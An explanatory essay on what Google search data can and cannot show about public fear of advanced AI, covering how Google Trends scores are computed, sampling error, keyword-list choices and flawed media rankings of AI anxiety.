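# What online search data can and cannot show about public fear of advanced AI

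## Why people look to search data for signs of fear about AI

People ask Google questions about artificial intelligence every day, and some of the questions suggest fear, such as "is AI dangerous", "will AI take my job" and "will AI kill us". Researchers, companies and journalists track these searches and treat them as a sign of how much the public fears AI. But if searches for "will AI kill us" doubled in a week, that would not necessarily mean fear had doubled.

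When search interest in a phrase about AI doubles in a week, the phrase makes up twice as large a share of all searches as it did the week before. This doesn't necessarily mean that fear has doubled. Some of the extra searchers may be frightened, but others may have seen a headline and want to know what the fuss is about. The starting level matters too. If one search in ten million becomes two in ten million, almost everybody is still searching for something else.

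A search query is the words a person types or speaks into a search engine. Figures on queries usually come from Google Trends, a free public tool that uses a sample of searches to show how popular a search is over time and by place. Its score, called search interest, runs from 0 to 100 and measures a query's share of all searches relative to that query's peak share. The score does not show how many searches were made or how many people made them.

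Writers who use the score often use attention, concern and salience interchangeably. Attention is how much people look at or look up a subject, whatever they feel about it. Concern is worry that people report when asked. In June 2025, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Salience is how high a subject ranks among the problems people think important. Someone can be concerned about AI and still give it low salience because rent and hospital bills matter more to them. A student with an essay due may look up AI often without being concerned about it.

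The phrase "afraid of AI" also covers different worries, from a fake phone call from a relative to the end of humanity. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system; fiction often shows it as runaway AI. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as bias, job loss, privacy breaches and deception. These worries can rise or fall separately. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) studied 30 years of New York Times coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about loss of control had grown in the later years. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online studies, tested a list of concerns that included both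 AI scams and the handing of more and more decisions to AI systems.

### What search data offer

Search data are free and available almost at once. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial on Google data for psychologists, point out that this helps researchers without large grants and anyone who wants to follow events as they happen. For *Mapping population mental health concerns related to COVID-19*, Knipe, Evans and colleagues (2020) downloaded search scores on 2 April 2020 that ran up to 30 March. The scores covered 20 topics, including unemployment, mortgages and loneliness, in four countries and worldwide. The researchers thought the alternative, a survey repeated every month or so, might cost more and produce results later.

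The record also goes back to 2004, so researchers can see what people searched for before an event that nobody expected. Vargas, Schiffman and colleagues (2020), in *Using search engine data to gauge public interest in mental health*, did this for 15 US mass shootings between October 2015 and May 2019. In July 2019, they compared searches in every state in the week before each shooting with searches in the week after, and found that searches for "gun" rose. To make the same comparison, a pollster would have needed a survey already running before each shooting. Google also offers figures for countries, regions and cities.

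Survey respondents also tend to give answers that make them look good, which people searching in private have less reason to do. Searchers choose their own words, whereas survey answers can depend on how the pollster phrased the question. But someone still has to decide which searches count as signs of fear, and that decision can shape the result as much as the wording of a survey question can.

Supporters of the method tend to be cautious about it. Moon and Barlev recommend "healthy skepticism" and additional evidence wherever possible. In *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, an overview of methods for studying health information online, Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto (2026) describe Google Trends as a measure of interest and information-seeking. They advise reading it alongside surveys or medical records. Google tells users that the tool "is not a scientific poll" and that a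 spike shows only that many people searched "for some unspecified reason".

### A precedent from politics

The best-known case for search data is a study of racism and votes for Barack Obama, *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014). Surveys measure racial prejudice poorly because many people will not admit to it. Stephens-Davidowitz measured it by the percentage of an area's Google searches that contained a well-known racial slur. His data covered 196 of the 210 US media markets (areas that share local television stations), home to more than 99% of voters. He used only searches from 2004 to 2007 because by 2008 dislike of Obama was prompting some of the searches that contained the slur.

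Stephens-Davidowitz then compared each area's search rate with Obama's share of its vote, controlling for the share John Kerry had won as the Democratic candidate in 2004. In places where people searched for the slur more, Obama did worse than Kerry's result would predict. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that without prejudice Obama's share of the national vote would have been 4.2 percentage points higher in 2008 and 4.0 points higher in 2012. That loss is 1.5 to 3 times what survey-based studies had suggested.

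The dispute over this result is more about the size of the effect than its direction. The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* argued that the map of slur searches resembled older voting trends. Democrats had been losing ground in Appalachia for years, and Western states tended to swing towards whichever party did not hold the presidency. Ohio County in West Virginia had moved towards the Republicans, relative to the country, by an average of 4.9 points per election between 1992 and 2004, and it moved by another 5.02 in 2008. But the article conceded that Democratic support across Appalachia as a whole fell by more than the trend, and that racism might explain part of the drop. The 2014 paper reports that its result survives controls for long-term trends in Democratic voting, and it finds no significant link between slur searches and changes in the Democratic vote for the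 House of Representatives.

Less of this carries over to AI than one might hope. As Moon and Barlev observe, the slur is so taboo that it is hard to imagine someone typing it without some prejudice. But a calm person can type "is AI dangerous". The privacy of searching also matters less here, since half of American adults were willing to tell Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Someone might feel foolish telling an interviewer that AI will end humanity, so searches could conceivably pick up that fear where surveys miss it. But Stephens-Davidowitz could compare his searches with election results, and there is no equivalent record for fear of AI.

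### Who uses search data on AI

Academics mostly use search figures to measure general interest, though they sometimes describe that measure in more ambitious terms. *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) discusses the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI moves beyond human control. But its search data compared worldwide interest in AI, cyber security and cyber risk, and their scores of 61, 73 and 3 in February 2021 don't show whether anyone feared a singularity.

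In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) studied how AI patents and the public's reaction to AI move together. They combined monthly US search interest in 20 AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023 into one index of "public response". As a check, they compared the index with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. The comparison rests on only three survey dates, and the Pew question measures awareness of AI, which people could have whether they fear or welcome it.

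The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes search data on OECD.AI, its observatory for AI policy. The data cover OECD and G20 countries from 2010 onwards and start from six subjects (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, robotics and automation). A map shows which related subject grew fastest in each country each year, and other charts rank the most popular ones. According to *Google Trends Data*, the observatory's method note, staff remove false matches such as "Adobe Illustrator", a drawing program also abbreviated as AI. The note's label for what the data measure, "public interest", is modest and accurate. Its search categories include business, education and software, but none covers risk or harm.

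Companies make bolder claims, often in material that also serves as publicity. The marketing firm Vendo Digital named job security as Britain's biggest AI concern in *The UK's most searched fears about AI, revealed by new search data*, a sponsored article in The Independent. It used estimates of monthly search volumes from Google's planning tool for advertisers rather than data from Google Trends. People in the UK searched for "will AI take my job" hundreds of times a month, which is weak evidence of national anxiety in a country of nearly 70 million.

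FutureCIO's *Global search data reveals industries most anxious about automation* describes a similar analysis by the website Gigacalculator, which ranked finance first in an "anxiety surge" because searches for AI alternatives to financial advisers rose 166%. But someone searching for an AI alternative to a financial adviser is more likely to be a customer hoping to save on fees than an adviser afraid for their job.

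A larger study came from the news site Cybernews and nexos.ai, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses. According to PCMA's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?*, they took US Google Trends data for January to October 2025 and grouped AI-related queries into five categories. "Control and regulation" had the highest average score, 27, followed by "Data and privacy" at 26, with job displacement last. Digital Journal reported this as Americans being more concerned with how to control AI than with losing their jobs to it. The control searches concerned governance, and a manager checking what the law allows would add to the score, though a reader could easily take the result for fear of AI that nobody can stop.

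Journalists also use Google Trends directly, and Google trains them to do so. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data* walks reporters through a story on the Zika virus and warns that the numbers are not absolute volumes. In October 2026, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported a threefold rise in US searches for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. Clearer Thinking's list of worries uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms people in essentially every domain. Anyone tracking the word as a sign of that worry would have mistaken the effect of Trump's new term for a surge in fear.

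People who work on AI risk or worry about it watch search data for signs that others are becoming interested. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them gather, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* asked why searches for both phrases jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high, and dropped back on 2 August. One commenter suggested that the cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI, launched on 6 June, but was not sure that the end date fitted.

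### From an event to a conclusion

All these uses depend on the same sequence of steps. It starts with an event or a story, such as the warning by a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic that supplied the headline for Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. This makes people curious or worried, and some of them type a query. Google turns the queries into a score, and someone then draws a conclusion about public opinion from it.

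PropertyCasualty360 (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported on a Cybernews and nexos.ai study that found searches about AI and job loss were low for most of 2025. Then rumours of large layoffs at Amazon surfaced, and in the week of 19 October search interest in the category rose 233% from the previous week. The publication presented the rise as a change in workers' anxiety. That may be correct, but shareholders, reporters and people whose jobs are not at risk also look up layoffs at Amazon, and Google Trends cannot distinguish their searches from those of frightened employees.

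Each link can fail in its own way:

- Between the event and the feeling, a story may make people curious without worrying them, or the analyst may credit the wrong story.
- Between the feeling and the query, many worried people never search, and those who do may use words that nobody is tracking.
- Between the query and the score, the number can move because other searches changed, because the sample was small, or because Google altered its methods.
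- Between the score and the conclusion, an analyst may label attention as fear, or treat the people who searched as if they were the whole public.

The first of these failures can affect even a measure that has passed a test. In the UK, searches about boredom had closely tracked the boredom that people reported in YouGov polls, with a correlation of 0.85. When Moon and Barlev extended the series, they found an enormous spike on 5 June 2023, because "ennui" was that day's answer in Wordle, the New York Times word game. News can also distort search data on more serious subjects. Knipe and colleagues found a jump in UK searches about suicide in February 2020 that coincided with the death of the television presenter Caroline Flack. Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza through searches, had a similar problem when news of an outbreak led healthy people to look up symptoms.

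## How Google turns searches into a score from 0 to 100

Google Trends uses a random sample of the billions of searches people make on Google each day. Google says the full record would be too large to process within minutes of an event. The company does not publish the size of the sample. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025) report in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that they emailed to ask how the sampling works and got no answer.

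The main steps after that are public. For a weekly chart of one query, they run as follows:

1. Google removes some searches, including quick repeats by the same person, queries with apostrophes or other special characters, and searches that its own AI products make.
2. It counts the searches that match the query and divides them by all searches from the same place and week. This gives the query's share.
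3. It sets the highest share on the chart to 100 and scales the other weeks to match.
4. It rounds each score to a whole number.
5. It shows 0 for any week with too few matching searches, to protect people's privacy. The cut-off is secret.

Someone who lies awake typing "will AI kill us" ten times in a row should therefore count about once. As a formula:

share = matching searches ÷ all searches

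score = 100 × share ÷ highest share on the chart

Suppose people in one country search for "is AI dangerous" 1,000 times in one week and 1,500 times in a later week, while the country's total searches grow from 10 million to 20 million. The query's share falls from 0.01% to 0.0075%, so its score falls from 100 to 75, although people searched for it 500 more times. Google News Initiative warns reporters that a falling line shows only that a term's share of all searches is shrinking. The score can also rise without any increase in searches for the query, if people search less for everything else.

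Google divides a term's searches by all searches because people search far more than they did in 2004, and without this step almost every line would slope upwards. But as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google Trends*, a term with two hundred searches a week and a term with two million can then both score 100.

A score can also change with the dates the chart covers. Suppose a query reaches 100 in the first week of May, on a chart that ends in May. If its share peaks four times as high in June, that week in May will score only 25 on a chart that runs to the end of June. Anyone who downloads one month at a time and pastes the months together will get a misleading line, because each month is scaled to its own peak.

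### Small numbers and false zeros

When Google Trends shows several queries on one chart, it scales them all to the highest point of the most popular query. Suppose "AI extinction" gets 1,000 searches in the week when "ChatGPT" reaches its peak of 400,000. "AI extinction" would score 0.25, which the website displays as "<1". If searches for it tripled, it would score 0.75 against the same peak, and the website would still display "<1". On a chart of its own, the same query would climb from 33 to 100, which could look like a panic, even though both charts are correct.

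Rounding can also distort percentage changes when scores are low. A rise of 233%, like the one Cybernews and nexos.ai found, could take a score from 30 to 100 or from 3 to 10. Rounding makes little difference to a rise from 30 to 100. But if the scores were 3 and 10, the true rise could be anything from about 170% to 320%, because a 3 covers everything from 2.5 to 3.5 and a 10 everything from 9.5 to 10.5.

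The zeros that Google adds for privacy are harder to deal with, because they remain even when the query is charted alone. Portugal-Nunes, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Changes Public Awareness about Food Sustainability and Dietary Patterns*, combined three phrases about sustainable food and still got no scores for European countries beyond the 12 they studied. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their data on flu-related searches jumped by 40% at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros roughly doubled between February and April. They suspect Google had updated its method. Someone tracking a rare AI query state by state could have mistaken the extra zeros for fading interest.

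Researchers can get fewer zeros by adding related queries together, since the combined total is more likely to exceed the cut-off. But then they can't tell which queries rose or fell.

Google also adds small random fluctuations to the data to protect privacy. These are most visible for rare queries, and Google warns that a one-off spike in such a query may not reflect any real searches. Many of the queries that sound most like fear of extinction are rare, so this warning applies to them more than to a common query like "ChatGPT".

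### How much the score varies between downloads

Sampling also adds random error. If the sample contains 25 searches for "AI extinction" in a given week, the typical error is about the square root of that count, which is 5, or 20%. Another sample of the same week's searches could easily contain 20 or 30. With 2,500 matching searches, the typical error would be 50, or 2%.

Comparisons between weeks are even less reliable, because both counts contain errors. If the true number stayed at 25, a gap of 7 between two weeks would be ordinary, but on a chart it would look like a rise of more than a quarter. The peak week's count also contains an error, and every other score depends on that count.

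Researchers can see this error by downloading the same chart on different days. Djorno and colleagues explain that Google stores its results until midnight UTC, so a second request on the same day returns the same numbers. A request the next day draws on a new sample.

Differences between downloads of the same query are small for very popular terms. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) gives COVID-19 in 2020 as an example. The differences can be large for less common terms. *Examining the Trends in Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, a study of searches about a chronic lung disease in Singapore, repeated one query on seven consecutive days in June 2020. The reliability of a single download was 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement. *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* describes ten daily downloads of four search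 terms in April 2014. The series differed slightly, with larger differences for earlier years.

These differences can change a study's findings. *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies* (2023) repeated the analysis from each of four published studies on 130 downloads. Some results barely changed, while others differed significantly. *Reliability of Google Trends* found that the correlation between searches and COVID-19 infections across Italian regions changed substantially depending on the day the data were downloaded. Some cities appeared in the data on one day and were missing on another.

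Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies published up to 2021 and found that the large majority did not consider whether their data were reliable across samples. Portugal-Nunes and colleagues, for example, state that they downloaded the data once for each country.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Franzén (2023), in *Big data, big problems*, argued that scientists should stop using Google Trends, after an unplanned test of whether its results replicated. Raubenheimer (2024), in *Of babies, bathwater, and big data*, re-examined her evidence, added more, and reached different conclusions about what had caused the anomalies. *Infodemiologists Beware*, which used a restricted version of the data for health researchers, found that downloads from different days agreed closely on general trends. A large rise that lasts for months will probably show up in any download,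 but a 15% rise in a rare query over one week may not.

### Averaging and cleaning the data

The simplest remedy is to download the same chart on several days and take the average. If the errors are independent, averaging four downloads halves the error, and averaging seven reduces a 20% error to about 8%. In the Singapore study, averaging seven downloads raised reliability from 0.55 to 0.90. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* tested the same method on searches for "GDP growth". Averages of seven samples correlated with one another at 0.95 in the United States and 0.92 in Brazil.

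But the errors in different samples may not be independent. York compared dozens of samples in *Using Google Trends Data for Global Research* and describes the variation between them as non-random. *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data* simulated Google's sampling and found that averaging removed only part of the error. Averaging also takes days, so a reporter cannot use it to find out the same day whether a warning about AI frightened people.

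Some researchers also clean the data. Djorno and colleagues grouped flu-related terms that rose and fell together, smoothed the lines and removed long-term trends, then used the results to forecast US hospital admissions for flu. Adding raw search data made the forecasts less accurate, whereas the cleaned data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level. But in studies of AI fear, smoothing would also flatten a real two-day surge in searches after a frightening headline.

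### Anchor terms and the Anchor Bank

Averaging doesn't correct for the changing scale, so researchers include the same query, called an anchor term, in every request to make the results comparable. If "AI extinction" is half as popular as "gardening tips" on one chart, and "robot uprising" is a quarter as popular on another for the same place and dates, then "AI extinction" is twice as popular as "robot uprising".

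To compare different periods, researchers need a control term whose own popularity holds steady. *Utilizing Big Data From Google Trends to Map Population Depression* (Wang, McCarron and colleagues, 2022) measured US searches about depression from 2010 to 2021 against six control terms, including "news", "facebook" and "netflix". Netflix became a much bigger company over that period. If searches for a control term grow, searches about depression will seem to fall by comparison, even if people are looking up depression just as often.

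A single anchor also fails when two queries differ greatly in popularity, because the less popular one's score rounds to zero. In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) gives the example of Arnstorf, a small Bavarian town that scored 0 in every week of 2019 when charted with Munich. His method, Google Trends Anchor Bank, links such queries through others of intermediate popularity.

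Suppose we add a third query, with 20,000 searches, to the invented figures for "AI extinction" and "ChatGPT". The third query scores 5 on a chart with "ChatGPT", which has 400,000 searches. "AI extinction", which has 1,000, scores 5 on a second chart with the third query. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives 0.25%, the correct ratio of "AI extinction" searches to "ChatGPT" searches. If searches for "AI extinction" triple, its score on the second chart rises from 5 to 15, so the increase is visible.

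Scores of 5 are still imprecise, since each could stand for anything from 4.5 to 5.5, and multiplying them compounds the error. West therefore discards any pair in which either query peaks below 10. He calculates that rounding causes the least error when each query in the chain is about 37% as popular as the next one up. Six steps of that size cover a 400-fold difference in popularity.

West built his bank from 100 foods and dishes plus six popular website names, and used "facebook" as the reference for all of them. To place a new query, his program compares it with an anchor from the middle of the list, then moves up or down until it finds one of similar popularity. This took two requests on average. Munich was about 2% as popular as "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003%. The method also corrected the shape of some graphs. Searches for the lakeside town of Rottach-Egern had looked like a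 blip in a single week, but they rose gradually over the summer.

*Tracking Population-Level Anxiety Using Search Engine Data* (Gilbert, Lu and Yom-Tov, 2023) used the Anchor Bank to compare 37 subjects that people associate with anxiety, such as pregnancy and jobs, across 50 countries from 2004 to 2020. A similar study could place dozens of AI queries on one scale. Sampling error and privacy zeros would remain, because the Anchor Bank corrects only for scaling and rounding.

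### Taylor Swift as a yardstick

A simpler way to convey a query's popularity is to compare it with searches for something familiar. Google suggests foods, celebrities or the weather. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the research group AI Impacts did this for AI in *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), which likened the method to putting a familiar object in a product photo to show scale.

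After ChatGPT's release, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift or the rapper Drake, but only about a third as much as for Wordle. Before the release, they usually searched for its maker, OpenAI, less than for Blockbuster Video, a chain that closed in 2014. Searches for OpenAI then rose about 15-fold, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung. Worldwide, searches for AI had been about as common as searches for dinosaurs for most of the previous decade, and were now about as common as searches for birds.

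AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had to be compared with much less popular search terms than Taylor Swift. Over ten years, worldwide searches for it had risen from the level of "digital scent technology" to that of colonising the Moon, and they had roughly quadrupled in the last two years. A chart of alignment by itself would have shown a steep climb from about 25 to 100, but the comparison with Moon colonies shows how few searches were behind it. Stewart could not tell whether the release of ChatGPT had affected alignment searches.

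Stewart made these comparisons by eye, without statistical analysis. The terms used for comparison also change in popularity. By early 2023, searches for Wordle had dropped to about a third of their spring 2022 level, and ChatGPT had only about a ninth as many searches as Wordle had in that spring. A reader who remembers Wordle at its height would therefore overestimate how popular ChatGPT was.

### Keyword Planner

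Keyword Planner, the advertisers' tool that Vendo Digital used for its UK figures, estimates the number of searches. Readers can compare that estimate with the size of the population, which they can't do with a Google Trends score.

Keyword Planner is less useful for timing. Google describes its advertising data as a guide to monthly and average volumes, and Google Trends as the tool for finer detail in real time. An average of 600 searches a month over a year could come from 600 searches every month, or from 300 in each of eleven months and 3,900 in the month of an alarming headline.

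Google Trends does give approximate counts in one place, its "Trending now" page, but only for searches that are currently surging.

### The Google Trends API

In July 2025, Google announced an official API for Google Trends, which lets programs request the data directly. According to Google (2025), the API's main advantage is that the scale stays the same from one request to the next. A researcher could download data for "AI extinction" for May and again for June, then join the two into one consistent series. They could also compare dozens of queries without linking small batches through shared queries. The website allowed comparisons of up to five queries at the time, and Google now puts the limit at eight.

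The API's numbers are still not counts. Google's announcement says that the data "don't reflect absolute numbers", although Search Engine Journal reported that sample results at the launch included a second figure that looked more like a raw value. Google does not say that the API removes sampling error or the zeros introduced to protect privacy.

The API covers only the past 1,800 days, or almost five years. In December 2026, that period goes back to about the start of 2022, so it includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2027 the API will no longer cover the release, and anyone who wants to compare searches before and after it will need to have saved the data or use the website instead.

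Few people can use the API yet. Google planned to admit its first testers around mid-September 2025 and to "start very small", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. In September 2026, Rijo wrote that Google was still restricting access to approved testers and had not published a price or a date for general release.

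## Choosing which searches count as fear of AI

The queries a researcher counts determine what the score measures. A score based mainly on searches like "will AI take my job" will track interest in jobs, whatever the study's title, and will barely change if people start to worry about extinction.

### False matches and missed matches

A list can go wrong in two ways. One is a false match, a search that the list counts as fearful although the searcher is not afraid. For example, a compliance officer at a bank may type "AI risk" to find out what regulators expect.

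A missed match is a fearful search that the list leaves out because the searcher used other words. Someone who thinks AI has ruined their career may type "can't find a job". National University's *AI, Skill Gaps, and the Fear of Being Left Behind* included that phrase in its search data, alongside "ChatGPT" and "job market". But people who are out of work for other reasons also search for it, so a list that contains it would show more "fear of AI" in any recession.

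A list of search phrases can miss fearful searches or include ones that are not fearful, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose fear of AI prompts 1,000 searches a week. A narrow list of phrases like "will AI kill us" matches 100 of them, plus 50 searches from people who are only curious. Two-thirds of its matches are fearful, but it misses the other 900 fearful searches. A broad list of anything about AI and risk matches 700 of the fearful searches and 6,300 others, so only a tenth of its matches are fearful. If a new law then prompts compliance officers to make 3,500 more searches that match the broad list, its total rises by half even though fear has not changed.

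False matches distort the total less when their share is steady. If a tenth of the broad list's matches were always fearful, its total would still rise and fall with fear. The total becomes misleading when that share changes, as it does after the new law, or when it differs between the countries a study compares.

### Search terms and topics

Google Trends can count either a search term or a topic. A search term matches the words people type, and in quotation marks it matches the exact phrase, with or without other words around it. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* gives the example of "banana sandwich", which matches "delicious banana sandwich" but not "sandwich banana". By the same rule, "is AI dangerous" matches "is AI dangerous for children" but misses "dangers of AI" and "is artificial intelligence dangerous".

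Google groups related queries into topics, across spellings and languages. The topic for London, for example, includes searches for "Londres", its Spanish name. Google recommends using topics where possible, partly because they allow for spelling mistakes.

Wippell and Dugan (2026), in *Endorsing narratives of white replacement*, chose a search topic rather than a search term for similar reasons. They tested whether US politicians drew public attention to immigration when they endorsed the conspiracy theory that elites are using immigration to replace white Americans. The search term "immigration" would have missed searches for "illegal aliens" or the Spanish "trámites de migración" (immigration paperwork), which the topic included.

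Topics have drawbacks too. *Key differences between search terms and topics*, a guide from the search-trend software company Glimpse, warns that Google does not disclose how it groups queries and can group them incorrectly. It advises checking a topic against individual search terms.

The bigger problem for studying fear is that a topic groups searches by subject, regardless of how people feel about it. A topic for artificial intelligence would include both "will AI kill us" and "best AI for homework". Wippell and Dugan wanted to measure searches for "white replacement", but these were too rare for Google's sample to give reliable figures, especially for single states. They used immigration in general instead, which was reasonable in a study of attention. Someone who replaced "AI extinction" with the topic of artificial intelligence for the same reason would mostly be counting searches by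 people who want to use a chatbot.

### Comparing languages

A list of English phrases finds only English searches. Germans usually abbreviate artificial intelligence as KI, and French and Spanish speakers as IA, so an English list would make people in Berlin, Paris and Madrid seem less afraid of AI than they are.

Translating the list helps, but a list with ten English phrases and four German ones will still make English speakers look more worried. Short words also cause false matches. "Ai" is Vietnamese for "who", so in Vietnam the search term "AI" would pick up searches for *Ai là triệu phú*, the Vietnamese version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

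A topic avoids some of this, but only for AI in general. For fear of AI, comparing changes over time within each language is safer than comparing search levels across languages.

### Building and checking a list

A careful researcher could build a list like this:

1. Write down which worry the list should capture, such as loss of control, and leave out phrases about other worries.
2. Ask ordinary people what they would type if they had that worry. Few frightened people would search for "existential risk".
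3. Look at the related queries that Google Trends shows for each phrase, and drop phrases that mostly match something else.
4. Fix the list before looking at the scores, because otherwise it is tempting to keep the phrases that rose.
5. Publish every phrase, so that other people can repeat the count.

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), a study of mentions of AI on web pages, shows what publishing a keyword list involves. Its appendix lists the keywords and explains how the researchers matched them. They counted "AI" only when it was in capitals, and did the same for BERT, a language model whose name is also a man's name. This method doesn't work for search data, because many people type their searches in lower case.

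The researcher can drop one phrase at a time to see whether the result depends on it. They can also chart the list beside a neutral query such as "AI news". If the two always rise together, the list is probably measuring attention to AI rather than fear of it. Wippell and Dugan compared immigration data from early 2025 with a fresh download from May 2026. The two series had a correlation of 0.98, and the main results held with either. This suggests the data are stable, but it doesn't show that the list is free of false matches, which could produce the same error in both series.

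### Matching peaks to the news

*Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data*, Darrell West's 2018 study for the Brookings Institution, used weekly US search data from 23 April 2017 to 27 April 2018 for artificial intelligence, robots, automation, jobs and privacy. West matched peaks in searches to events in the news to look for the causes.

Some of the matches are convincing. Searches about privacy were steady until late March 2018, when news broke that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. Searches about robots peaked in January during the Consumer Electronics Show, a trade fair in Las Vegas where companies displayed new robots.

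Some links between search peaks and news events are less convincing. Brookings linked one of the highest peaks for AI, in April 2018, to the European Union's plans for an AI research hub. Few Americans probably searched Google because of EU research policy, and Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before Congress the same month is at least as plausible a cause. Almost any peak can be matched to some event in a year of technology news. A stricter test would have been to choose the events first and then check whether searches rose after each of them.

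The list also included searches for "jobs", which Brookings used to see how people responded to new technology. These searches produce many false matches because people who search for "jobs" are mostly looking for work. In the city rankings, Monroe, Louisiana, scored 100 for interest in AI and San Francisco scored 46, which may reflect small samples more than high interest in Monroe.

Brookings acknowledged the main limits: search data show interest but not whether people feel positive or negative, and results depend on the terms chosen. The study's title still refers to "views" of AI.

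### Ranking countries by fear

In April 2023 a website called Blocles4u gave countries a "fear score". *Study: US most afraid of AI, according to Google searches* (Washington Examiner, 2023) reports that the site used Google's Keyword Planner to examine more than 1,000 keywords. The site counted searches containing phrases such as "will AI", "how AI", "can AI" and "AI risk", looked at their growth over the previous three months, and ranked the United States first.

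Most of these phrases are the beginnings of questions. "How AI" matches "how AI works", and "can AI" matches "can AI write a poem". "Is AI" could also match "what is AI", a search that rose 643% in a year in the United States, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *More people in the United States are searching about AI on Google*. Someone who asks what AI is may not know enough about it to be afraid. IT Business also listed "does AI have feelings" and "artificial intelligence in education" among the study's keywords, which a philosophy student or a teacher might type as part of their work.

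The way the study combined the numbers favoured large countries. Keyword Planner, unlike Google Trends, doesn't divide by all searches in each place, and without that step, as Google explains, the places with the most search volume would always rank highest. Dividing Blocles4u's scores by population gives a rough idea of the difference:

| Country | Fear score reported by IT Business | Population in 2023 (millions, approximate) | Score per million people |
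|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 393 | 335 | 1.17 |
| India | 205 | 1,430 | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | 81 | 68 | 1.19 |
| Philippines | 60 | 115 | 0.52 |
| Canada | 38 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Germany | 28 | 84 | 0.33 |
| Australia | 12 | 27 | 0.44 |
| Vietnam | 10 | 99 | 0.10 |

The US lead disappears, and India drops from second place to seventh. The two news reports quote only English phrases. If the whole list was in English, that could explain why Germany and Vietnam also score low. The US score is uncertain too, since the Washington Examiner gives it as 363.

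Adding growth to volume makes the score even harder to interpret. Suppose people in one country make 100,000 of these searches every month, while monthly searches in another grow from 20,000 to 60,000 in three months. Either country could rank first, depending on how much weight the score gives to growth. In April 2023, ChatGPT had also been out for less than five months and many people were looking up AI for the first time, so fast growth could easily have come from curiosity.

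A ranking like this makes good publicity because it gives reporters in every country on the list a local story. ZeroBounce, a company that checks whether email addresses are valid, later produced an "AI Anxiety Score" about jobs, which adjusted for population. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *U.S. Mexico, UK, 11 others fret over possible job losses to AI*, the United Arab Emirates had 17% of Canada's search volume but, after this adjustment, 92% of Canada's anxiety score.

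Freelance Informer reported that ZeroBounce's search terms included "AI taking over" and "AI dangers", and treated them as signs of worry about losing jobs. But someone searching for "AI taking over" could equally fear losing control of AI, or be trying to remember the name of a film.

Vendo Digital's UK study, which named job security as Britain's biggest AI concern, had the opposite weakness to Blocles4u's. The Independent reported that it used exact-match keywords. This excludes "what is AI", but a count for "will AI take my job" would also miss a nurse who typed "will AI take nursing jobs". The newspaper added that many of the searches were questions and took this as a sign of "a public seeking clarity" about AI, which is a more cautious reading than its headline about the UK's "most searched fears".

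### Sorting searches into kinds of worry

The 2025 study by Cybernews and nexos.ai sorted US searches into five kinds of worry, which at least avoids treating fear of AI as a single thing. Allwork.Space's *AI Anxiety Surges In U.S. Workforce, Privacy Concerns Dominate* (2025) gives some of the keywords:

- Control and regulation: "is AI legal" and "AI regulations"
- Data and privacy: "AI privacy" and "is AI private"
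- Job displacement: "AI job loss" and "AI taking jobs"

The other two categories covered bias and ethics, and misinformation and trust.

Searches for "is AI legal" are weak evidence of anxiety. People ask whether something is legal when they are thinking of doing it, so many searchers may have wanted to sell AI-generated pictures or use a chatbot at work. Someone who feared AI would be more likely to ask how to stop it. Searches for "is AI private" are a better sign of concern, because a person might type that before pasting a medical letter into a chatbot. But that concern is about a present harm and may be mild.

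Control and regulation came first by a single point, and such a small gap could disappear if the researchers added or removed one keyword.

The averages may not show which worry people searched for most. If the researchers charted each keyword separately, each score was relative to that keyword's own peak, so one large spike would lower the keyword's average for the rest of the period. Suppose that, over the study's ten months, people search for one phrase 500 times in almost every week, with a peak of 600, and for another 2,000 times in most weeks and 20,000 times in one week of alarming news. The first phrase's average score is about 83 and the second's is about 12, although people searched for the second more in every week. Job displacement, which came last in the study, had a large spike like this in October. Charting all the keywords together, or linking them through a shared anchor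 term, would avoid this problem.

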